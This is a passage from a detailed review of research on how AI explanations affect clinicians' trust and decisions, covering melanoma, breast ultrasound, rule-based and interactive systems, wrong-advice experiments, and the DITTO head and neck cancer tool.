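In the first phase, clinicians had marked the features behind their own diagnoses. When both they and the AI diagnosed melanoma, they also trusted the AI slightly more if its features overlapped with theirs (correlation 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). The AI's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", which many of the clinicians didn't accept.

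In the last phase, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. This is worrying because Chanda and colleagues had adjusted the confidence levels to reflect how often the AI was right, so clinicians had good reason to trust the low-confidence diagnoses less.

### More explanation for breast scans

In a smaller experiment, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested whether more detailed explanations increase trust. They recruited 28 American clinicians, including 17 radiologists and 5 oncologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was right 81% of the time. They saw ten images at each of four levels of explanation, always in the same order.

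| What the AI showed | Trust (5-point scale) | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.03 | 74% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 2.98 | 74% |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | 3.09 | 66% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 2.89 | 67% |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant. Accuracy was about seven points lower at the two fullest levels of explanation than with the diagnosis alone, and clinicians found the fullest level harder to understand. The fullest explanations always came last, so tiredness may explain part of this. This was the only study in the imaging review that found no effect on trust, and Ud Din and colleagues rated it among the eight with a low risk of bias.

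Trust was 0.75 to 0.94 points higher at every level than before the experiment. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that using the system built trust, whatever the explanation. That may be right, but the earlier trust question was about AI in oncology or radiology generally, while the later ones were about a specific suggestion on the screen.

As in the melanoma study, trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.85). Some of that probably comes from the screen layout. Clinicians rated how much they agreed with the suggestion and then, right below, how much they trusted it, and people tend to give similar answers to similar questions.

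A second paper on the same 28 clinicians, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), examines mental effort and the AI's displayed confidence. It counts a prediction as low-confidence if its probability was under 90%. Clinicians trusted low-confidence predictions 0.16 points less than predictions shown without probabilities, and took longer over them. The abstract says that high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the reported rise was 0.10 points and wasn't statistically significant.

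The fall in trust may not come from the displayed confidence level either. An AI's confidence is usually low for images that are hard to read, and a clinician may doubt any diagnosis of such an image. Chanda and colleagues could check for this because their clinicians had also rated the same diagnoses without seeing the confidence level. Trust barely differed between high- and low-confidence diagnoses whether or not the clinicians saw the confidence level, which makes the melanoma result more convincing.

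The 2025 paper also concludes that high confidence made clinicians over-reliant and less accurate, but the figures behind this claim look like a misprint. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for high-confidence predictions (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low-confidence ones (p = 0.675). These figures imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 21 points, whereas the two standard errors for trust are almost equal. Swapping the p-values would make the standard errors for accuracy similar too, but the significant drop would then be for low-confidence predictions, and harder images are an obvious explanation for that. Swapping the two drops instead would also make the standard errors similar, and would strengthen the claim. Until someone corrects the figures, they are not good evidence of over-reliance.

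The explanations had little effect on mental load. Ratings of mental demand didn't change significantly at any level. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the AI added the tumour's location, but that was the only significant result among six comparisons, and it would no longer be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### Text written by a language model

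Explanations can also be hard to read, so some researchers now use a language model to explain them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts or highlighted images from AI systems, some of them for predictions of heart attack and death. Each person saw every picture with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and people's sense that they understood the model rose from 3.61 to 3.96.

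Truss and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and did not specifically recruit clinicians. They didn't test whether people understood the pictures correctly, noticed errors, or followed the predictions. Almost all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding, which the researchers accept could be real or illusory. Illusion is a serious possibility, since the imaging review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's explanations.

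The texts may also have raised trust by promoting the models. The language model had instructions to end by describing how the system helps users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. One text, about a system that finds faulty circuit boards, reported that highlighted images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that could raise people's trust in the system whether or not they understood the picture. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same performance figures.

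### What else affects trust

Interviews support the link between trust and agreement. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", and seven interviewees wanted explanations that matched how they already thought. But an explanation that only repeats the clinician's own reasoning may earn trust without adding anything. Explanations should be most useful when the model and the clinician disagree, and *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, cites two studies in which explanations became more important during disagreement. Four interviewees in the 2026 study said that a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge their view.

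An explanation also has to be accurate where clinicians can check it. Only one study in the imaging review found that trust fell. In it, ten radiologists were shown which parts of a prostate scan had influenced an AI. The highlighted areas were often inaccurate, and the radiologists trusted the AI less as a result.

Clinicians can ignore an explanation, so it matters how much effort it takes to understand. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two studies by Naiseh and colleagues of physicians and pharmacists, one on cancer prescribing and one on chemotherapy. In the first, some participants skipped explanations that delayed their decision or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm their first impression. In the second, participants found explanations easiest to understand when they showed similar cases or what would change the advice. Several said they would be reluctant to use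 the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

The evidence on experience is less consistent. In the language-model study, people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most trust, perhaps because the pictures had confused them more. Two of the clinicians interviewed about alerts thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. In the breast cancer experiment, trust did not differ significantly by age or years of experience, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

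Time spent using a model may affect clinicians' trust more than these experiments could show. The HIV clinicians whom Wu and colleagues interviewed said they would come to trust a system by using it alongside their own judgement for a while. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that followed clinicians over time to see whether their trust became better matched to the AI's performance.

### Do these results apply to rules and patient clusters?

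Only one of the 51 imaging studies used mainly rule-based explanations, and none of the ten studies in the older review was about patient clusters.

The best recent test of rule-based explanations is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Each prediction came with three explanations, in random order. An attribution explanation scored how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to drop out of the highest-risk group. A rule listed conditions that together were enough to keep the patient in that group, which in one example were raised lactate, extra oxygen, fast breathing and a fast heart rate.

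Clinicians reported that all three types of explanation increased their trust, and attribution had the strongest effect. This fits the earlier finding that people rate rules as harder to interpret than a plain list of factors. However, the survey had no condition without explanations, and it asked clinicians whether they agreed that each explanation had increased their trust, which makes a positive answer more likely. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so every explanation supported a believable prediction. The comparison between the three types is therefore more informative than the finding that all three increased trust.

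Each of Brown and colleagues' rules explains one prediction for one patient, while the head and neck rules describe patient clusters or patterns across many earlier patients. Brown and colleagues cite only one earlier study that compared how all three explanation types affect clinicians' trust. In that study, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues wrote the predictions and explanations by hand.

Whether clinicians want to see rules may depend on their job. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed four physicians and four nurses in intensive care a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen gave more detailed explanations, including simplified rules for how the system had reached its recommendation. The physicians found that screen useful, but the nurses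 found it too detailed. The groups were small, and the questionnaire covered each explanation's clarity, suitability and appeal, but not its effect on trust.

The melanoma system works much like a rule. It diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two features from a fixed list, and a dermatologist can check each feature on the image. For a rule like {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth}, the patient's record shows an oncologist whether the patient had taste problems and nausea, but not whether such patients are more likely to have a dry mouth later. With a patient cluster, the oncologist can check the doses but not whether the group is meaningful.

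This difference probably limits how far the imaging results apply to rule-based models. A radiologist immediately stops trusting a heat map that highlights the wrong part of the prostate. But a rule that arose by chance looks the same as a sound one, so clinicians would have to judge it by its plausibility or by who recommends it.

One study suggests that a rule's reputation strongly affects how much clinicians trust it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared versions of an AI tool with the Centor score, a well-known clinical rule for judging whether a patient has strep throat. Clinicians reported less trust in two of the AI versions than in the Centor score, even though one explained which features contributed to its advice and the other described how well the model performed. The researchers attribute this to the rule's familiarity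 and its endorsement by bodies such as the American College of Physicians. The head and neck rules have no such endorsement, so clear drawings alone may not make clinicians trust them as much.

### Why a higher score can be worse

The benefit of more trust depends on which predictions clinicians come to trust more, though most of these studies treat more trust as an improvement. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians rate their trust from 1 to 10.

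| | Trust when the model is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Explanation A | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Explanation B | 6.5 | 3 | 5.8 |

Explanation A has the highest average trust but doesn't help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Explanation B does, but it has the lowest average trust of the three. A would look best in a study that reported only average trust. Similarly, the radiologists' loss of trust in the prostate AI may have been a good result, since its explanations were inaccurate.

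Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the ten studies they reviewed had tried to work out how much trust would be appropriate. Naiseh and colleagues' chemotherapy study, one of the ten, shows why this matters. Participants were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot the incorrect ones.

Trust scores also don't always predict what clinicians do. In the strep throat study, clinicians reported less trust in the AI's advice than in the Centor score, but they were more likely to agree with the AI.

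## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A clinician who follows a model's advice more often doesn't necessarily make better decisions, because some of that advice may be wrong. In the experiments that come closest to separating reliance on advice from decision quality, explanations often made people more likely to follow advice but seldom improved their decisions much more than the advice alone did. Few of these experiments used rules, and the most direct test of rules recruited members of the public rather than clinicians.

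### Persuasion and help

Suppose a model advises a clinician on 20 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 14. Because each decision has only two options, she decides correctly whenever she follows correct advice or rejects incorrect advice.

| | Right advice followed (of 14) | Wrong advice followed (of 6) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
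| Persuasive explanations | 13 | 5 | 18 | 13 + 1 = 14 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 13 | 1 | 14 | 13 + 5 = 18 |

Without explanations, the clinician follows 12 recommendations and rejects eight, of which four are right and four are wrong. With persuasive explanations, she follows 18 but makes no more correct decisions, because three of the six additional recommendations she accepts are wrong. With explanations that expose errors, she follows 14 and makes four more correct decisions than she did without explanations.

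For decisions with two options, the totals are enough to work out how much wrong advice someone followed:

$$w = \frac{F - C + W}{2}$$

The number of wrong recommendations followed is w = (F − C + W)/2, where F is the number of recommendations followed, C the number of correct decisions, and W the number of wrong recommendations. For the persuasive explanations, w = (18 − 14 + 6)/2 = 5. So if explanations make people follow more advice without changing how many correct decisions they make, half of the extra advice they follow is wrong.

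Even a rise in accuracy can come from persuasion alone. If a model is right 90% of the time and its explanations persuade a less accurate clinician to accept all its advice, her accuracy would rise to 90%, but she would catch none of the model's errors. To detect this, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report separately how participants responded to it.

### Rules compared with examples

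In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), a study of explainable AI (XAI), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues compared rule-based explanations with example-based ones. Each of their two experiments divided 45 people from the Dutch public into groups that received rules, examples or no explanation. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictional system advised them, using factors such as exercise, alcohol and sleep.

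The rule explanations gave the threshold behind the advice, for example that the person had slept less than six hours. The example explanations described two similar past situations, one where the same advice was correct and one where the alternative was correct. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants saw 30 new ones, predicted what the system would advise, and chose which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules were better at choosing the factor, but neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. (The paper prints an F statistic of 14.8 for the prediction test next to a p-value of 0.264. An F that large would be highly significant, and the same number appears for the other test, so it is probably a copying error.)

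People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. Across all participants, however, this feeling did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the advice (correlation of −0.007) or chose the right factor (0.19). A study that only asked people whether they understood would have overstated the benefit of the rules.

The second experiment used 45 new participants and a system that was right two thirds of the time. Participants learned from practice cases with feedback that the system made mistakes. In the 30 test cases, people given either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. If accuracy stayed the same, the formula above implies that half of the extra advice they followed was wrong. Accuracy rose slightly with explanations,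 so the share may have been a little less than half, but groups of about 15 people are too small to be sure.

The evidence that examples persuade people is stronger than the evidence that rules do. The p-value for the difference from no explanation was 0.049 for rules and below 0.001 for examples. The researchers calculated the figure for rules after excluding one person in that group who followed only a third of the advice, and they acknowledge that this exclusion affected the result.

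Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that neither kind of explanation improved decisions because both describe a single recommendation without giving a causal reason for it. Several participants said they wanted to know why a rule held. The mined rule {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth} also gives no causal reason, so oncologists would have to supply one from their own knowledge.

Clinicians may be harder to persuade than the public. Digital Health Insights reports on a dermatology study in which trained clinicians resisted a language model's explanations much more than lay people did when the explanations didn't match their own judgement. The clinicians became more accurate overall with the AI, but the explanations weren't particularly helpful for improving their diagnoses.

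### How explanations change advice-taking in health workers

Health workers can be persuaded, though. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors, to estimate the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. Each person made an estimate, saw the AI's prediction and then estimated again. For one patient they saw only the prediction, and for another they also saw an explanation that highlighted which conditions in the patient's history had influenced the AI.

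The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

The AI always predicted a heart attack, which counted as 100%. A nurse who raised her estimate from 40% to 60% would have moved 20 of the 60 points toward the AI's prediction, for a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, so at least half of the participants ignored the unexplained prediction.

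Explanations therefore changed what people did but did not significantly change their stated trust, confidence or intention to use the system. Many did not like the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that the decision became "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

This experiment can't show whether the explanation helped, because all the predictions were correct. Participants might have moved their estimates just as far towards wrong advice, and Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test wrong suggestions. The formula for advice-taking also doesn't account for direction, so someone who moved from 60% to 40%, away from the advice, would still score 0.5.

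The chemotherapy study mentioned earlier, in which explanations didn't help participants spot incorrect recommendations, recruited 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023). A summary from King's College London lists five conditions: no explanation, local explanations (of a single recommendation), global explanations (of the model as a whole), example-based explanations and counterfactual explanations.

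*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* concludes that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance. Practitioners judged an explanation partly by whether it suited the constraints of their job. Even the types of explanation they found easiest to understand may not help them recognize wrong advice.

### Tests with wrong advice

Researchers know how to test for this problem but rarely do. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), the AI's explanation could be wrong as well as its advice. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only 6 explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

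| What the studies measured | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are best for usefulness, which researchers usually measured by asking clinicians their opinion, and worst for safety. Six studies are too few to give a reliable success rate, and each included only 6 to 28 clinicians.

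In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time. The review describes this in one place as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions and in another as the rate for predictions in general. Agreeing with 86% of all predictions would be reasonable if about that many were right. In the mixed study, explanations made six clinicians more confident both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

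A larger experiment on cancer screening by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gives firmer evidence. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them incorrect. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on the incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their totals because people had produced the explanations instead of software. The result may therefore not represent existing software well, but it is no less relevant to whether this kind of explanation can work.

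The review also describes an eye-tracking study that suggests one reason for such results. Physicians gave explanations no more visual attention when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor who only glances at an explanation can miss even a clear sign of an error in it.

Explanations may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on flawed algorithms. Panigutti and colleagues cite work that suggests this, including Jacobs and colleagues' 2021 study of antidepressant selection.

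In the two studies with better safety results, clinicians had to do more than read a justification. In one they saw similar earlier cases, and in the other they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. With similar cases, the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, so even a successful design had a modest effect.

### What do explanations add to the AI's advice?

In the review, 23 of 34 studies reported better decision-making. Some of those studies compared an AI that gave explanations with no AI at all. An accurate prediction can improve a doctor's decisions by itself, so that comparison can't show what the explanation contributed.

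One study that the review presents as positive shows how misleading this can be. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a heat map. Most of the improvement came with the prediction, and the further 0.8 points with the heat map weren't statistically significant.

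The heat map probably changed very few of the neurosurgeons' decisions, and 31% of the changes it did cause were for the worse. If all 35 read every scan, there were 875 readings, so a gain of 0.8 points means about 7 more correct ones. Assuming each change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, about 18 changes would produce that gain, roughly 12 or 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse.

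Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a similar pattern among ten ultrasound specialists who estimated fetal age. The specialists used a model that explains its estimates with representative images, called prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, and some specialists did worse with explanations than without. The average gain of 1.4 days could arise, for example, if explanations reduced the error of seven specialists by 3.5 days and increased that of the other three by the same amount.

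Fuller explanations may even do harm, since accuracy was lower with them in the breast ultrasound experiment. In another experiment in the review, adding coloured heat maps to AI predictions didn't make 16 orthopaedic doctors more accurate.

The type of explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. Ten radiologists were no better at detecting prostate cancer on MRI with heat maps and similar methods. In another study, seven radiologists scored the same kind of scan better when they had interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, which relate the AI's reasoning to features doctors already use in diagnosis. The two studies differed in other ways, and both were very small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

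It may still be the more relevant result for the head and neck systems, because a rule about taste problems or the dose to a salivary gland also uses oncologists' own terms, unlike a coloured patch on a scan. But oncologists can't check a mined rule against a single patient's record.

### An interactive system for kidney disease and pregnancy

Most of these experiments used fixed pictures, but a newer study let clinicians explore the evidence behind a prediction. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians from nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics at Chinese hospitals. They ranged from students and nurses to chief physicians.

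AICare draws a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits and ranks the measurements that influenced it. Clicking a measurement adds its history to the curve. The screen also compares the patient with a wider group and shows a summary written by a language model. The nephrology staff estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the records.

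The researchers analysed accuracy only for eight participants from one nephrology department. With five patients per person in each condition, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Correct assessments | Plain records | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 senior clinicians | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| 3 junior clinicians | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| All 8 | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

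The overall gain was four correct assessments, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). The differences for senior and junior clinicians weren't significant either. Three junior clinicians are too few to show whether experienced clinicians gain more from such a system, but the question is worth studying.

Across all 16 participants, average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and perceived workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale. Both changes were statistically significant. A lower workload helps busy doctors, provided that accuracy doesn't suffer. The benefit of higher confidence is less clear, because the study doesn't show that clinicians were right more often.

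The plain records came without any AI prediction, so the study can't separate the effect of AICare's explanations from the effect of its predictions. The accuracy of those predictions is also unclear. The paper reports that the model was right for 8 of the 10 nephrology patients, but the other scores printed with that figure imply 3 deaths among the 10, while a table of the selected cases lists 5.

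The interviews suggest how an explanation could help clinicians judge advice rather than just accept it. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a risk, though the patient's record showed none. She said if a conclusion contradicts common sense, "the doctor cannot trust it." Another doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature.

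The first doctor used the explanation to find an error, and the second used it to question her own habits. Either use could lead to better decisions. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, but the main results don't include clinicians' accuracy on those patients, so we can't tell how often the explanations helped clinicians notice the model's errors and how often they made those errors more convincing.

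### Willingness to act, and what happens in real care

Clinicians almost always say that explanations would be useful in practice. They did so in 20 of the 22 imaging studies that measured this, mostly by rating usefulness or how well the system would fit into daily work. AICare's features also scored about 80 out of 100 for usefulness. These ratings measure whether clinicians think they could act on an explanation, not whether they do. The two can differ: when advice came with an explanation, the health workers took more of it but were not significantly more willing to use the system.

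Decisions made in a laboratory study are better evidence, but they still don't affect any patient. The decisions in the AICare study didn't either, although its title calls it a "real-world user study". The participants were clinicians and the hospitals had already installed the system, but the test used records of past patients whose outcomes the researchers knew.

According to Ud Din and colleagues, only 4 of the 51 imaging studies evaluated explanations in real or nearly real patient care. Their findings differ:

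- In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heat maps while they were reading chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.
- At three centres, a system that explained its results in real time significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound.
- At six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations of fetal growth scans useful in about three quarters of cases. This is a finding about their opinions, not their decisions.

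The emergency department result is a reason not to assume that an effect found in an experiment will carry over to a busy ward. It doesn't show that the heat maps failed, because the physicians received them together with the predictions and may have ignored both. They may also have reached the right diagnosis without help.

None of the cancer studies described here is among those four. The neurosurgeons and the readers of breast and prostate scans all worked in experiments. The review also found that researchers had focused on what clinicians think and do, and that none had measured whether patients fared better.

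## Can an interface keep clinicians from trusting a model too much?

Persuasive explanations do the most harm when clinicians are already inclined to believe the model, and the head and neck team has seen this more than once. Wentzel and colleagues say their flawed earlier models were accepted uncritically partly because of a communication gap, since model builders and clinicians may each be unable to spot such problems alone.

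Marai and colleagues describe a more serious case. In 2025, clinicians unconditionally trusted the predictions of DITTO, a digital twin that the team had designed partly to prevent this, in cases where the team knew that some predictions were wrong. The article doesn't give the number of clinicians or cases, or describe which warnings were on the screen. The account comes from people who know the system well, but it isn't an experimental result.

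Some of the trust that Marai and colleagues describe is reasonable. Clinicians around the world consult the collaboration's public risk tools, and the team's own clinicians attribute this to validation on large datasets from several centres. Validation is a good reason to trust a tool in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular prediction is wrong.

### What DITTO shows beside its recommendation

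DITTO is more complex than a rule set. It learned from about 530 patients with cancer of the middle throat and covers three decisions: chemotherapy before radiation, chemotherapy during radiation, and neck surgery. One set of neural networks predicts how a patient would respond to each treatment. Another network recommends a treatment in one of two modes. The "imitation" mode predicts what MD Anderson's doctors would have done, and the "optimal" mode looks for the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Most users preferred the imitation mode.

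Wentzel reports that some clinicians trusted their own experience over such models, while others trusted the model even when it didn't make sense. The team therefore surrounded the recommendation with four cues that might make a clinician stop and think.

The first is a comparison with similar patients, shown in green beside the model's output in purple. DITTO finds the earlier patients most like the new one and compares those who had the treatment with those who didn't. To make the comparison fairer, it keeps only patients whose estimated chance of receiving the treatment was close to the new patient's. It relaxes this limit until each group has at least five people, so a survival figure of 40% could mean two patients out of five. DITTO also measures similarity using the internal calculations of the network that makes the recommendation, so the comparison isn't an independent second opinion.

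The second cue is a confidence interval around each predicted outcome. DITTO repeats the prediction at least 20 times, randomly switching off part of the network each time, and shows how much the results vary. A narrow interval means the network gives a stable answer, which may still be wrong.

The third is a chart of how much each feature contributed to the recommendation. It starts from a default patient and adds the contributions one at a time:

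$$f(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_i a_i$$

Here f(x) is the model's confidence in the treatment for this patient, f(x₀) is its confidence for the default patient, and aᵢ is the contribution of feature i. If the default confidence is 40%, lymph node spread adds 25 points, tumour stage adds 10 and age subtracts 5, the chart ends at 70%.

The choice of default patient affects which influences the chart can show. DITTO uses the most common value for features such as sex and race, so its default patient is white. A feature that matches the default gets a contribution of zero. The chart can show that race influenced a Black patient's recommendation, but it can't show this for a white patient, even if changing the patient's race would reverse the advice.

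The last cue is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on how typical the patient is. DITTO measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

In this formula, x is the network's numerical summary of the patient, μ is the average summary for the cohort, and Σ describes how the numbers in the summary vary together. The interface shows a thumbs-up for a patient whose distance is below the 75th percentile and a thumbs-down for one above it.

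The thumb replaced a histogram of the whole cohort that several clinicians had misread, some thinking that a patient in the middle was best and others that the left was best. The thumb is simpler, but a clinician could easily take a thumbs-up to mean that the recommended treatment is right, when it means only that the model was built on data from similar patients. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since patients at the 74th and 76th percentiles get opposite symbols although they are almost equally typical.

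### A patient for whom the figures disagreed

In the first DITTO case study, a clinician and a data-mining researcher examined an African American patient with a large tumour. The imitation mode recommended chemotherapy during radiation. The patient and all of the most similar patients had received this treatment, and nothing on the screen yet indicated a problem.

DITTO predicted with high confidence that the patient had an 89% chance of surviving five years, but only 40% of the similar patients had survived two years, and none of those who had the chemotherapy had survived five. The contribution chart showed that race had added 33 percentage points to the model's confidence in chemotherapy, making it one of the main reasons for the recommendation.

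When the evaluators changed only the patient's race to white, the model recommended against chemotherapy with 73% confidence, and survival among the similar patients was much higher. A recommendation alone would have hidden all of this, so the display worked as its designers intended.

It couldn't show which survival figure to believe, and there were reasons to doubt both. In the team's own tests, the survival model had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The predicted 89% is also close to the 86% survival rate that Wentzel and colleagues cite for many head and neck cancer patients, so it may have reflected the average patient more than this one. If the 40% came from a group of five, its 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 85%.

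The display couldn't show why race had an effect either. Since the imitation mode copies past decisions, the 33 points might mean that doctors had treated Black patients differently. Race might also have been a proxy for another factor, or the network might have picked up a chance pattern in a small number of patients. The evaluators concluded that race affects doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, and that this needs further study.

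That may be true in general, but the treatment figures in the paper's appendix don't show an obvious gap. They imply that 36 of the 47 patients not recorded as white (77%) had chemotherapy during radiation, compared with 374 of the 489 white patients (76%). A difference could still exist among Black patients alone, or among patients with similar tumours. But a clinician who saw only the chart would probably assume a large gap in past treatment.

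The clinician also tried the optimal mode, in which race changed the recommendation by less than one point. It advised against chemotherapy because it predicted more feeding tubes and more aspiration (food or liquid entering the airway), with no clear benefit. But this mode isn't a reliable check, because it recommended chemotherapy during radiation in only 10.8% of cases, while about three quarters of the cohort had received this standard treatment.

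In the second case, the model advised against chemotherapy, but all the most similar patients had received it. The clinician thought the model's advice fitted the patient's low tumour stage and light smoking. The evaluators suggested that the earlier doctors might have had personal preferences or known something missing from the data, such as a patient having only one kidney. When the clinician entered heavier smoking and wider lymph node spread, the model switched to recommending chemotherapy, with 52% confidence. The switch showed that the model responded to the factors in the guidelines, but it didn't explain why the earlier patients had received chemotherapy.

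In both cases, disagreement on the screen led to a useful investigation. But the team had chosen the patients and discussed them with the evaluators, so it's unclear whether a clinician working alone would have investigated. Wentzel and colleagues acknowledge that someone who over-trusts the system could take an explanation as a justification. That person might see the 33 points as a medical reason to give Black patients more chemotherapy.

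### Explanations for people who aren't curious

According to Marai and colleagues, broader audiences ignored DITTO's gallery of similar patients. Some outside physicians liked it, but if many clinicians ignore the gallery, it can't protect them from a wrong prediction.

Marai and colleagues think this problem affects most visual explanations of AI. Researchers in their field set out to increase trust, partly because early evidence suggested people would be reluctant to adopt AI. They also designed for model builders and early adopters, who enjoy exploring how a model works. Marai and colleagues argue that most other people have "as much interest in XAI as we have in understanding spam filtering". People don't investigate a spam filter even when they see it fail, and a clinician who fully trusts a model has even less reason to open another panel.

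The article therefore proposes a shift from exploratory displays, where users look for problems, to explanatory ones that show the problems without a click. It sets out several directions for research:

- Displays could show gaps or imbalances in the training data by default.
- A gallery of past failures could help people recognize the kinds of cases a model gets wrong.
- Comparisons of performance on training and test data could warn that a model had memorized its patients.
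- Small charts over time could show whether a model was getting worse as patients or treatments changed.

Safeguards against over-trust have to be noticeable without getting in the way, which is difficult. When designing DITTO's thumb, the team also considered plain text warnings, which resembled the disclaimers people ignore on chatbots, and more prominent markers, which obscured the prediction. Marai and colleagues present their agenda as a set of open questions. They use DITTO's thumb and green comparison line as their example of a design that needs no interaction. Clinicians over-trusted DITTO anyway, so showing a warning by default may not be enough.

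### What happened when researchers tested the remedies

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two common explanation tools. One, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, much as DITTO's chart does. Although they build models for a living, the data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This makes it doubtful that a contribution chart alone would make an oncologist more sceptical.

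Giving people control may even increase their reliance on a system. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing bias, describes an experiment by Solomon in which people who believed they had customized a recommendation system were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was accurate. Letting clinicians choose between DITTO's two modes could have the same effect.

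Another approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 members of the public. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognized, so participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

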